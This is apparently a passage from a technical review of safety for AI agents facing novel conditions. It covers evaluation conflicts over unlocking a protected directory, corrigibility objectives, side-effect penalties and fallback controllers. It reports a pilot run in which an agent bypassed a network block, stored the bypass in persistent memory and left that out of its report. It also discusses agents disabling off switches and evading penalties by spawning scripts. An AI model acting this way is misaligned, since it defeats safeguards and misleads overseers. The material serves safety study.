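Newer models were not clearly safer. Five of the 13 specific behaviours that Jha and colleagues tracked became more frequent with each step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, although they ran far fewer tests on most of these models than on GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model they tested, behaved unsafely in 53 of 80 pilot runs, about the same rate as in the whole study. But it was more open about its unsafe behaviours and failed to mention only 32% of them. Stronger models released since then may have different rates.

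### One repair, two scores

Singh and colleagues give a read-only directory as an example of novelty, and they say that an agent could adapt by restoring write access. Jha and colleagues list changes to access controls among the unsafe behaviours. Applied to the locked directory, the two sets of rules would give roughly these scores:

| Response | Under Singh and colleagues' rules | Under Jha and colleagues' rules |
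|---|---|---|
| Saves the results to a backup folder the user named | Fails if the test expects the original location | Safe |
| Puts the main figures in its reply | Fails | Safe |
| Stops and reports | Fails | Safe, unless it suggests weakening the lock |
| Unlocks the directory and saves the file | Succeeds by adapting | Unsafe if the directory counts as protected |

The studies conflict because they assume different things when nobody has said whether a change is allowed. Singh and colleagues' instructions for generating tasks treat altered permissions as something the agent must "inspect and correct". For analysing runs, they tell the judge not to infer unstated constraints, and violating a stated one doesn't affect whether a run counts as adaptation. Jha and colleagues assume instead that a protected resource is off limits without clear authorisation. They rate a change to its permissions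 as medium severity if the agent attempts it and high if it succeeds. The rating is low only for suitably limited changes to content the agent produced itself.

Both defaults lead to odd results. Under the first, an agent gets full marks for removing a lock that protects a backup. Under the second, an agent that stops and tells the user exactly how to remove the lock can receive a medium rating, even though it has left the decision to a person. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't show that an agent's behaviour is safe, and that an agent may violate operational constraints in completing a task.

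Before it acts, the agent needs permission for this particular change from someone with authority over the lock. Administrator rights aren't enough, because they make the change technically possible but don't show that anyone entitled to decide has agreed to it. A user who owns the directory can give that permission, but a user's request to save a file there doesn't override a lock set by an administrator. An organisation could also set a standing rule, for example that the agent may restore write access to directories it created itself but must ask about all others.

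A better test would vary the authorisation and keep everything else the same. Suppose each task with a locked directory comes in two versions. In one, a note from the administrator says that the lock is a mistake and that the agent may remove it. In the other, the note says that the lock protects a backup. An agent that always removes the lock, or never does, gets half the tasks right. Only an agent that reads the note and follows it can get them all right. Singh and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their pipeline, to test whether agents respect access boundaries. A third version, without a note, would need somebody to answer the agent's questions, and neither study provided that.

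### Correction should succeed

Users who cancel a task and developers who retrain an agent also interrupt its work. An agent that learns to get past whatever interrupts its task may get past these interruptions too. In one run of Jha and colleagues' pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent found that a network block prevented it from reaching the data, recorded this and stopped. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then made it continue. The agent bypassed the block and saved the method to a memory that later sessions can read. Its final report mentioned the bypass but not the saved method. Jha and colleagues did not test whether a later session would use the method. Across the pilot, this setting raised the number of unsafe behaviours from 39 to 52.

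A bad state can be resilient too, like that of the turbid lake, and *Quantifying resilience* describes eroding such resilience as part of a manager's work. For an agent, what should persist depends on the disturbance:

| Disturbance | What should persist | What should give way |
|---|---|---|
| The disk fails | The task | The agent's method |
| The user cancels the task | The agent's readiness to stop | The task |
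| Developers train the agent not to unlock directories | The new behaviour | The old habit |
| A thief retrains the agent to ignore its safeguards | The safeguards | The thief's changes |

The last two cases are difficult because the thief and the developers both change the agent by training it. A model that holds on to its old behaviour during training is harder for either of them to change.

### How firmly training takes hold

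Developers first pretrain language models on an enormous amount of text, then align them by fine-tuning on far less data to make them helpful and safe. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied how easily further training undoes alignment. It calls a model elastic if a small amount of later fine-tuning takes it back towards its pretrained behaviour.

Their theory treats a model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small amount of later data. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$, after normalisation. Ji and colleagues derive that

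$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model loses its fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further, and the alignment data are the weaker spring. The result depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they name as the main limitation of the theory.

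They tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. They saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning and collected each snapshot's answers to the same kind of question. Then they trained earlier snapshots on later answers (forwards) and later snapshots on earlier answers (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The difference ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). However, the two directions use different answers, so part of the difference may be because the earlier answers are easier to predict.

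The second prediction is rebound: a more thoroughly aligned model returns faster to its pretrained state. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more desirable examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up performing worse. The decline slowed after an initial fall, which was faster in larger models (among versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory and attributes rebound to a stronger restoring force in models that alignment has moved further from their pretrained state.

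A model's parameters don't change until someone trains it again, so "resistance" and "rebound" don't mean that the model pushes back by itself. The experiments also used small, older models, so we can't infer from them how strong the effect is in the models behind today's agents. They are still a reason for developers to check whether a correction lasts. If developers train the coding agent not to unlock directories and later train it to cope with novelty, they should then test whether it has started unlocking directories again.

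### Putting correction above the task

Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to accept correction, including shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to achieve it with five separate objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Deference: propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the agent off.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
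4. Avoid actions that remove future options, which is a penalty on side effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with weights far enough apart that lower objectives can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. In Nayebi's scheme, waiting for approval scores +1 on deference and acting without it scores −1, a difference of 20 after weighting. Waiting leaves the off switch as it was. Acting without approval could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from side effects and 2 from the task, 19 in total. So the agent waits for approval before unlocking the directory, however useful the file would be.

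This works only if the task's value has a limit. If the task could be worth between −2 and 2, the possible gain would rise to 21, and the agent might act without approval. Chamon and colleagues' drone exceeded its thrust limit for a similar reason.

Nayebi proves that an agent which maximises this sum is corrigible in a single step, and that small errors in learning the objectives lead to a correspondingly small probability of failure. The proof for longer tasks applies only if each safety margin is larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights after the last weight is multiplied by the limit on the task's value. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. An agent with such a discount factor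 values a reward two steps ahead at less than 1/81 of an immediate one, so it could hardly plan a long programming task.

Strict deference also has a practical drawback. An agent that asks for approval at every step may send hundreds of requests a day, and the people approving them may stop reading them. Nayebi's guarantee of benefit assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever its proposed action would be worse on average than shutdown. It also assumes that shutdown does no harm on average.

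### Easy to correct, easy to misuse

One objection is that an agent that accepts correction will accept it from anyone who controls the means of correction, such as a dishonest employee or a thief with an administrator's password. An agent with firm values of its own might refuse. Nayebi's results support part of this objection. They include a proof that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good, since a malicious overseer wouldn't switch it off. Ji and colleagues raise a related worry that models whose parameters anyone can download will become easy to misuse if their alignment becomes easy to reverse.

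One reply is that people can be given the power to stop an agent without the power to direct it. Most misuse requires the agent to act, while the most urgent corrections only require it to stop. Developers could let anyone affected by the coding agent pause it, let only the owner of a directory authorise changes there, and require two people to approve retraining. The agent could then stop when a stranger tells it to, but refuse the same stranger's request to delete a backup. Nayebi's order of priorities also offers some protection because it ranks truthfulness and low impact above any task a user assigns. However, stopping can cause harm, as in the spending limit example, and an attacker could pause an agent that other people depend on.

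This reply doesn't help against someone who can rewrite the agent's parameters. Nayebi accepts that attackers could overwrite the five objectives, and proves that no procedure can determine for every modified agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but protection has to come mainly from controlling who can access the parameters.

Making the agent refuse correction wouldn't solve this problem, because an attacker who can rewrite its objectives can also remove the refusal. Refusal would help against weaker attackers, who can give the agent instructions but can't change its parameters. But the agent would have to judge which corrections are legitimate, and if it judged wrongly, its developers would have to overcome the same refusal to fix the mistake.

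## Objectives that penalise side effects

Nayebi ranks avoiding side effects just above the task, and the task can never outweigh it. A low-impact objective is more flexible. It rewards the agent for doing its task and penalises it for changing its surroundings more than the task requires. Such an objective appeals to designers who expect novelty, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone.

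Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks need irreversible changes. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban would rule out omelettes. With a penalty, the agent can make the omelette if the reward outweighs the broken eggs, but it still has reason not to break a vase just to save a few seconds. The same flexibility allowed Chamon and colleagues' drone to exceed its thrust limit, so the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the designer's choice of baseline, measure and weight.

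### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works well if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant to show what can happen when something else changes it too. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and the sushi isn't in its way. But once the person has eaten the dish, nobody can restore the starting state, so most of the measures tested penalise the agent. The agent avoids the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, a kind of behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues call interference. A coding agent with this baseline would likewise have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting old files.

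The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. In that state, the person eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break, a behaviour called offsetting.

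*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. An agent that moves a vase is penalised once, when it moves it, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt where it will later break, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the agent has to compare a simulation of doing nothing after its latest action with one of doing nothing instead of that action.

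| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when it began | Interference |
| Inaction | The state if it had never acted | Offsetting |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if it had skipped its latest action | Delayed effects, unless it simulates them |

### Measuring the deviation

Many measures of deviation start from reachability, which describes how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

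$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever arriving. The unreachability measure is

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t),$$

which is large when the agent can't get back to the baseline.

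This measure penalises a small irreversible change as much as a large one. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the side. Even the sideways push can't be undone exactly, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. Both moves therefore receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter path.

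Relative reachability solves this by averaging the lost reachability over all $n$ states $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The brackets $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ mean that a gain counts as zero:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big]_+$$

Suppose there are ten states, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing. A shortcut earns 1.0 but leaves only four reachable, so the penalty is 0.6 before weighting. A detour earns 0.9 and leaves nine reachable, for a penalty of 0.1. The agent prefers the detour if

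$$0.9 - 0.1\beta > 1.0 - 0.6\beta, \qquad \text{that is, if } \beta > 0.2.$$

The weight can also be too high. Doing nothing earns 0 and incurs no penalty, so the agent stays idle if $\beta$ is above 9. The workable range here is wide, from 0.2 to 9, but it can be much narrower. If the detour earned 0.85 and left five states reachable, it would be the best choice only when $\beta$ was between 1.5 and 1.7. A designer who tried 10, then 3, then 1 would see the agent stay idle at 3 and take the shortcut at 1. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that an agent can jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour as designers lower the weight step by step.

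Turner and colleagues generalised relative reachability by replacing states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward it could still collect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

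The absolute value penalises gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. This matters for correcting the agent. An agent that is switched off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the off switch makes it more able to pursue all of them. If the objective penalised only losses, the agent could disable the switch without penalty.

### Early tests in simulated worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small gridworlds. The agent was supposed to complete its task without wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. "Yes" marks the best possible outcome:

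| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same with a starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same with an inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
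| The same, but charging only for losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The baseline and the treatment of gains explain most of the differences. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and treated gains as they do. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five goals were enough in the crate test.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, meant as a yardstick for progress on side effects. Its worlds follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded agents for creating or removing certain cells and measured how much they disturbed green patterns that the reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network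 derived from random exploration. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

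They also tried a cruder penalty based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. It worked well where nothing moved by itself, and on two tasks it prevented more side effects than the auxiliary goal did. Where yellow cells appeared at random, however, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

These results are encouraging about complexity but less so about novelty, because the main comparison tested agents in the eight worlds they had trained in. In a further experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

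This line of work mostly predates today's language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have studied such agents' side effects mostly in evaluations. One exception is *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which penalised language-model agents for granting favours that harm an absent team. Harm among the "trap favours" in its tests fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%).

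### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

A fixed weight that suits one environment may not suit the next. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, let the weight change during use. They also replace the auxiliary goals with a group of scorers, which can be anything that rates an action, such as small language models that look for dishonesty or harm. The penalty for action $a$ is

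$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where $q_i$ is the rating from scorer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious action, such as doing nothing or deferring to somebody. The scorers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. An action becomes expensive if their ratings of it differ from their ratings of the cautious one.

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes accordingly:

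$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer accepts, and $\eta$ scales each adjustment. With both set to 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps cancel one violation, so the weight levels off when about one step in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ steps

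$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the initial weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight at which the agent always takes the cautious action. The proof covers any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, which makes it attractive under novelty. It is weaker at the beginning. If $\bar\lambda$ is 0.8, $\lambda_0$ is 0, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are 0.1, the bound is 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.109 after 1,000.

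They tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by acting unethically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its options. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
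| Always cautious | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed close to the targets. At a target of 15%, the penalty did not reduce the reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. In another experiment, weaker models also kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent's rate of harmful changes near the chosen target, although the agent solved fewer problems.

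The games suited the method in that the cautious action could not cause a loss. It was whichever option had the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. Elsewhere, the guarantee depends on the assumption that the cautious action never causes a loss. If it causes a loss of 0.2 every time and the target is 0.1, each loss raises the weight, which pushes the agent further towards the cautious action. Once the agent always chooses that action, the weight keeps rising and the agent never tries anything else.

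A bound on the average also doesn't limit any single loss. With a target of 1%, an agent may cause about 100 losses in 10,000 steps, and the bound still holds if one of them is the deletion of the only backup. The weight rises only after the damage, which is too late if nobody can repair it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and needs separate monitoring for them.

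The agent also drifts towards the target, because the weight falls whenever harm is below it. Overman and Bayati simulated an agent that crosses a grid with many animals in summer and few in winter. In a 70-step summer run, it did less harm than an agent with a fixed weight (61 against 88). In winter, when the grid was safer, it took more risks, exploring 36 cells instead of 19 but doing more harm (55 against 19). This is sensible if the harm is repairable and the target reflects what people are willing to accept.

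### Open options and ecological resilience

Low-impact objectives mainly protect the agent's surroundings. They don't help the agent complete its task when conditions change, and they may make it give up sooner, since doing nothing incurs no penalty. Turner and colleagues (2019) justify the penalty as a way to keep recovery possible. Designers will sometimes specify the wrong reward and correct it later, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment.

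An agent can keep every state reachable and still reduce ecological resilience, the size of the disturbance a system can absorb. In the lake model with $b = 0.42$, the water stays turbid once phosphorus exceeds about 0.54. If an agent that can add phosphorus but not remove it raises the level from 0.1 to 0.5, the lake will still clear by itself, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ every state remains reachable and the penalty is zero. Yet a further increase of 0.05 would now make the lake permanently turbid, while at the start it would have taken more than 0.44. The agent has used up most of the lake's resilience without a penalty, much as fishing used up the resilience of Lake Michigan's trout.

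The penalty works better if the agent's model includes such pushes. If there is a 10% chance of one before the lake clears, the reachability of the clear states falls from 1 to 0.9, and the agent incurs a penalty for the difference. Relative reachability can therefore protect ecological resilience against disturbances in the model, but it gives little protection against unforeseen ones.

Some versions penalise any change from the starting state. An agent that takes sushi off the belt to preserve that state resembles the managers who suppressed natural variation in forests and rangelands. The inaction baselines allow changes made by other people, but they can still discourage the agent from making improvements. If the coding agent makes an extra backup, files become easier to restore, and attainable utility preservation penalises that gain. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system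 that discovers, while doing its job, how to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. A penalty would discourage the system from capturing it. Designers could penalise only losses, but then the agent may disable its off switch.

Another limit of a reachability penalty is that it depends on whether the agent can undo a change, not on whether anybody allowed it. After unlocking the locked directory, the agent can lock it again in one step, so the penalty for unlocking it is tiny, or zero if $\gamma_r = 1$. The penalty is larger only if the agent overwrites something it can't restore. An agent with a low-impact objective therefore still needs rules about permission.

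### What novelty does to the penalty

A penalty for making states unreachable can cover only the states an agent knows about. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the agent treated one state as unreachable from another until it had found a path between them. A state it had never encountered therefore counted as unreachable both before and after an action, so the agent could destroy the only way to that state without incurring a penalty.

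Turner and colleagues' random goals offer a partial answer. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, including goals nobody listed. Five random goals were enough in a gridworld, and one was enough in SafeLife, which suggests that damage often affects many goals at once. This is plausible for a broken machine or a full disk, but less so for one confidential file, which may affect very few goals yet matter a great deal to one person.

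Counting states also ignores their value. Suppose the coding agent can delete files but not recreate them, and a state is the set of files that exist. Each deletion halves the number of reachable states. Under relative reachability, deleting the only copy of a backup therefore incurs a penalty of 0.5, while deleting two temporary files incurs a penalty of 0.75. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats a more extreme example, where a measure based on the movement of large objects gives a larger penalty to a slight shift in the planets' orbits than to the death of everyone on Earth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback how much each state matters. This would help, but it would require some of the work that a general penalty was supposed to save.

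Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer a scale for distinguishing minor damage, such as a broken vase, from a catastrophe. One end is the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent. The other, which they call orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. If these are 100 and 0, an outcome worth 99.9 is 0.1% of the way to orthogonal value, and one worth 20 is 80% of the way. The scale helps theorists say what a penalty should prevent, but an agent couldn't use it directly without knowing what people value.

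A wrong model of the world makes the penalty unreliable even when the agent knows all the relevant states, because the penalty compares predictions of what happens if the agent acts and if it doesn't. The 2018 experiments used a perfect model to predict the results of doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues' planning agents also had perfect models. Their agent without a model failed the off-switch test because it missed the delayed effect. A coding agent may believe that a nightly backup covers a directory when somebody turned the backup off last week. It then predicts that overwriting a file there is reversible, and receives almost no penalty for destroying it.

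Better prediction can make an agent that is penalised for side effects too cautious. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes almost everything, including the weather. An agent that predicts all these changes in detail is penalised for every action and ends up doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. A step to the left may change which day it rains next year without changing the chance of rain. Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put this proposal into practice when they wrote.

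Sometimes inaction is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the penalty is measured against doing nothing, the agent wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Small impacts can also add up without a matching penalty. In the example with the files, the first deletion adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25 and the tenth adds less than 0.001, so the more damage the agent has done, the smaller the penalty for doing more. The stepwise baseline doesn't change this, because relative reachability still divides by the total number of states. Attainable utility preservation avoids the problem by dividing by what the agent can still achieve. If every state is one of its goals and delays don't matter, each deletion adds 0.5.

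Neither measure works well with several agents. If ten agents each add 0.07 units of phosphorus to a clean lake at the same moment, the level rises to 0.70, above the threshold of 0.54. If any one of them had done nothing, the level would still have reached 0.63. Each agent therefore compares the turbid lake with a baseline in which the lake is also turbid, and none is penalised for the collapse. Somebody has to set a limit for the whole group to prevent it.

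An agent may also cause side effects through something it creates. Naiff and Goel describe how a penalty on gaining power can fail if the agent builds a second agent, because the penalty depends only on what the original agent can do. For example, a coding agent might avoid the penalty by scheduling a script with broad permissions. Penalties on losing abilities don't have this loophole.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

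Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the premise that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can't later put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, rather than penalising deviations. Each task consists of reaching some state.

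By itself, this brings back interference, because an agent that takes the sushi from the belt can still do later tasks that involve sushi. The researchers therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. If future task $i$ would take $N_i(s)$ steps from the agent's actual state and $N_i(s')$ steps from the baseline, and there is no chance involved, the agent's credit for it is

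$$\min\big(\gamma^{N_i(s)},\, \gamma^{N_i(s')}\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent receives a reward of 0.59 instead of 0.81 for a task that takes two steps from its own state and five from the baseline, so it gains nothing by making the task easier. If the sushi would have been eaten anyway, tasks that need it give no reward whether or not the agent takes it, so the agent has no reason to do so.

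They tested this in gridworlds that included the sushi belt, a vase standing on the shortest path, and puzzles in which the agent collects coins from behind boxes. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per run:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes with coins | Three boxes with coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
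| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method needed too much memory for the largest puzzle, and the approximation was less reliable. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the version with a baseline removes the incentive to interfere, but only in deterministic environments. In those environments it also creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it has the same problems with unknown states and wrong models. Its main advantage is that designers can specify which future tasks matter. If restoring the backup is one of those tasks and has a large weight, deleting the backup carries a large penalty.

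The 2020 paper also argues for comparing the agent's behaviour with inaction from the start, rather than step by step. Suppose an agent opens the door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase stays intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

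This makes offsetting possible again, and the coding agent can do both the good and the bad kind in the same task. Suppose the administrator has allowed it to unlock the directory for one file. The open lock and the new file are both deviations from what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent therefore has a reason to lock the directory again, which is what the administrator wants, and a reason to delete the file once it has collected its reward. Designers could keep rewarding the agent for as long as the file exists, but Lindner and colleagues object that an agent with a continuing reward also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They propose that the agent use a causal model to distinguish the effects of completing the task, which it should leave alone, from changes it made only along the way, which it may undo. This requires a task with a recognisable end, such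 as a saved file, and they leave open how it would work for a continuing job such as keeping a server running.

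## Fallback policies: stopping, handing over and asking for help

Most low-impact objectives compare an agent's actions with doing nothing, and so assume that doing nothing is acceptable. Designers often make a similar assumption when they give an agent a fallback policy, a simpler or more cautious behaviour that it switches to when it judges its normal one unreliable. The agent may stop, hand control to a person or another program, or ask for help. It only needs to recognise that its usual method may have become unsafe, even if it doesn't know how to do its task under the new conditions. However, fallbacks also depend on assumptions that can be false in new conditions.

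A fallback has four parts:

- Trigger: the condition that starts the fallback. For the coding agent, this could be an error message saying that it may not write to a directory.
- Switch: the mechanism that selects a safe behaviour and gives it control. A separate program could block all the agent's commands except those that read files.
- Safe behaviour: what the agent does in the meantime. It leaves the directory alone, keeps its results in temporary storage and tells the user.
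- Way back: how normal work resumes. The user names another directory, and the agent continues from the stored results.

A suspended agent needs a separate condition for restarting. Suppose a monitor suspends the agent when the estimated risk exceeds 0.5% and releases it as soon as the estimate drops below that. If the estimate hovers around 0.5%, the agent will stop and start repeatedly, perhaps leaving a file half written each time. A lower limit for restarting, say 0.2%, prevents this by introducing hysteresis.

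### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a general fallback design called the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. Crenshaw (2008) explains that the system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

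For example, a fast, complicated sorting program may contain bugs, while a slow, simple one is easy to prove correct. A checker tests whether each result from the fast program is in order and contains the same items as the original list. Without the second test, the fast program could pass by returning an empty list. If the result fails either test, the slow program sorts the original list. The user always gets a correct list, and usually gets it at the fast program's speed.

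University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Sha's, gives the probability that a system works without failure for a time $t$ as $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. Suppose that $\lambda$ is proportional to a program's complexity divided by the effort its developers put into it, and that a team with a fixed budget could build one complex program with a failure rate of 0.1 per year. It could also divide its effort:

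| Design | Chance of a year without failure |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 90.5% |
| Three complex programs that vote, each with a third of the effort | 83.3% |
| A complex program and a fallback a tenth as complex, each with half the effort | 99.6% |

The three voting programs do worse than the single one because each gets too little effort. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide summary of Sha's paper, also concludes that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. The 99.6% figure assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the checker is perfect. If the checker misses 5% of the complex program's failures, the chance of a year without failure drops to 98.8%, which makes failure about three and a half times as likely.

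A moving car can't return to an earlier state the way a sorting program can start again from the original list, so the simple controller has to take over while the system can still be saved. Engineers work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits. This region resembles a basin of attraction for the system under the simple controller. The switch lets the complex controller act only if the next state will still be inside the region.

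Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. The switch checks the car every half second. Between checks, the complex controller could accelerate by as much as 2 metres per second every second, so the car might travel 5.25 metres and reach a speed of 11. The distance it needs is

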